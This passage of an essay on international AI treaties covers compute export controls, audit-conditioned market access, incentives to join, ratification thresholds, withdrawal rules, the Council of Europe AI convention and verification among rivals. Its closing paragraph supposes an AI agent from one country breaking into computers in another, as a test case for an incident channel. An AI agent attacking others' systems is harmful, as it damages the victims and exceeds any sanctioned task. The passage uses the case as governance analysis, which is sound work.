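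Rented computing power is easier to withdraw than chips a country has already bought, which keep working after a ban. A cloud company can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and increased its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. To enforce such a rule, cloud companies have to find out who their customers really are, and they lose business when they turn customers away. Friendly governments may also decide that they can't depend on American data centres and build their own, which would leave the United States with less influence later.

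### Making customers conditional on safety

Middle powers have few frontier developers but many customers. Under Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's plan, described earlier, these countries would open their markets only to companies that accept audits and testing.

Whether a company complies depends on how much it earns in the member countries. A developer making a yearly profit of $6 billion there would comply if the audits and delays cost it $1 billion. It would withdraw if enough members left that the remaining markets were worth less than $1 billion to it, so the plan needs a few large economies more than many small ones. The EU is the natural core because its AI Act already lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

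This could hurt the members in two ways. Their businesses might get the best models months late or not at all, while competitors elsewhere used them. The American government might also retaliate, as it threatened to do over the global minimum tax. A coalition that wanted to resist would need to agree beforehand on how to help a member that the United States singled out.

The plan could also make a treaty more attractive to American companies. A developer that already had to pass audits for Europe, India and Japan would have less to lose from the same rule at home, and would want its competitors to face it too. But like other rules on sales, the plan would not cover models that companies use only internally.

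More than 30 political leaders have called for an international AI agency. Their support could help a government defend the idea at home, but calling for an agency is much easier than admitting inspectors or giving up access to a popular model.

### Rewards for joining

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could offer members chips, access to the best models or a share of the income from those models. Countries without frontier developers would give up very little by joining, so modest rewards might be enough to persuade them.

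Rewards are harder to arrange between the United States and China. In the example of the two racing countries, the leader signed only when it kept 5 of the 8 points. So the follower would have to let the leader earn more from AI, perhaps by opening its market to the leader's companies. China is unlikely to accept that while it expects to catch up. Giving China chips would have the opposite effect, because they would help it catch up.

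Suppliers could reduce that danger by keeping the chips in data centres that inspectors monitor, so that China could use them to serve customers but not for a forbidden training run. China would gain some of the economic benefit of AI with less of the military advantage. The United States would have to accept a smaller commercial lead and trust the monitoring.

Governments would give up less by sharing safety research. If a rival also uses a better method of keeping AI agents from attacking other computers, everyone benefits. A government would still want to check the research first, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful to an army.

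### When the treaty takes effect and how a state leaves

A government may hesitate to join first because its companies would face limits while other governments waited. The treaty can prevent this by taking effect only when enough important states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the gases it controlled. It took effect less than 16 months after governments adopted it.

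The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gave each of 44 named countries a veto by requiring all of them to ratify it before it could take effect. It has never taken effect, because several of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

An AI treaty could instead take effect once states with a set share of the world's compute had joined. Suppose the United States had 70% of the world's AI accelerators, China 15% and everyone else 15%. If the threshold were 90%, the treaty couldn't start without both the United States and China. At 80%, it could start without China if most of the others joined. The higher threshold would keep the United States from being bound by limits before China was, but it would also let China block the treaty. The parties could avoid some delay by starting chip registration immediately and applying limits on training only once both countries had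 joined.

The treaty would also need rules for withdrawal. Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw after a few months' notice. If limits and inspections ended when a government gave notice, it could start a forbidden training run the same day. A country with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, so the limits and inspections would have to continue until the notice expired.

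A departing state would also keep any chips it had received as a reward for joining. American nuclear cooperation agreements deal with a similar problem by giving the United States the right to demand its equipment back if the other country ends international inspections. A similar right over chips would be hard to enforce against an unwilling government. Chips that stopped working without a renewed licence would solve this if engineers could make the mechanism secure, but few governments would want to depend on equipment that a rival could switch off.

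### The treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. Britain, the EU and the United States, then under President Biden, signed it. China did not take part in the negotiations.

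The convention sets no compute threshold and creates no licences. It excludes national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet in use, which is the stage at which a training licence would apply. Each party can apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or use other measures instead. Parties report on what they have done, but no international body can punish them.

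These gaps made the convention easier to sign, but they also mean that a government could comply fully and still let companies train any model they like. Negotiators could learn from the convention how governments with different legal systems agree on common wording. To extend it to training limits, however, they would have to reopen the exceptions that led governments to sign.

### Whether rivals could keep an agreement they don't trust

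Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that a strict treaty is possible soon. The United States says it won't slow down, each country thinks it can win the AI race, and inspectors can't yet see everything they would need to. A weak agreement is also risky because it could persuade the public that governments have dealt with the problem.

A government may also fail to carry out a promise it meant to keep. China's leaders can ban unlicensed training, but they rely heavily on provincial and city officials to enforce the ban, and those officials want local companies to grow. The illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China may have been such a failure. A civilian regulator would also have little power over the army. The alleged smuggling of chips to China by men linked to Super Micro suggests that the United States has enforcement problems too.

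Other countries would find it hard to tell a secret government programme from a local failure, but they could judge the government by its response. The treaty could require a government to switch off the chips at a suspicious site as soon as inspectors reported it, and to investigate afterwards. A government that had lost control of a local official would have little reason to refuse, while one running the project itself would have to stop it or reveal that it was cheating.

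None of this requires the two countries to trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they agreed in 1987 to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors watching. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. This example is encouraging about inspections but less so about AI, because both countries kept many other nuclear weapons that could serve the same purpose.

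Rivals can also limit what they lose to a cheater by moving in small steps. Suppose an agreement has twelve monthly steps, and each step brings each country 1 point if both comply. A country that cheats gets 2 points that month, but the other then stops cooperating. Cheating in the fourth month gains 1 extra point and gives up the 8 points still to come. A country comes out ahead by cheating only in the last month, so the agreement would need benefits that continue past that point, such as a steady supply of chips.

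Step-by-step cooperation works only if a country can't win the race by cheating for one month. Registering chips and exchanging test methods are safe early steps because a country loses little if others cheat. A compute cap is riskier because a hidden training run could produce a model that no later penalty would take away. Governments would therefore want good evidence from the early steps before accepting a cap.

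The incident channel could provide some of that evidence with little effort. Suppose an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. If the first country's government reported the break-in before the victims discovered it, that would be a sign of good faith. If the victims found out first and that government denied it, the victims' government would know not to rely on its declarations about training runs.
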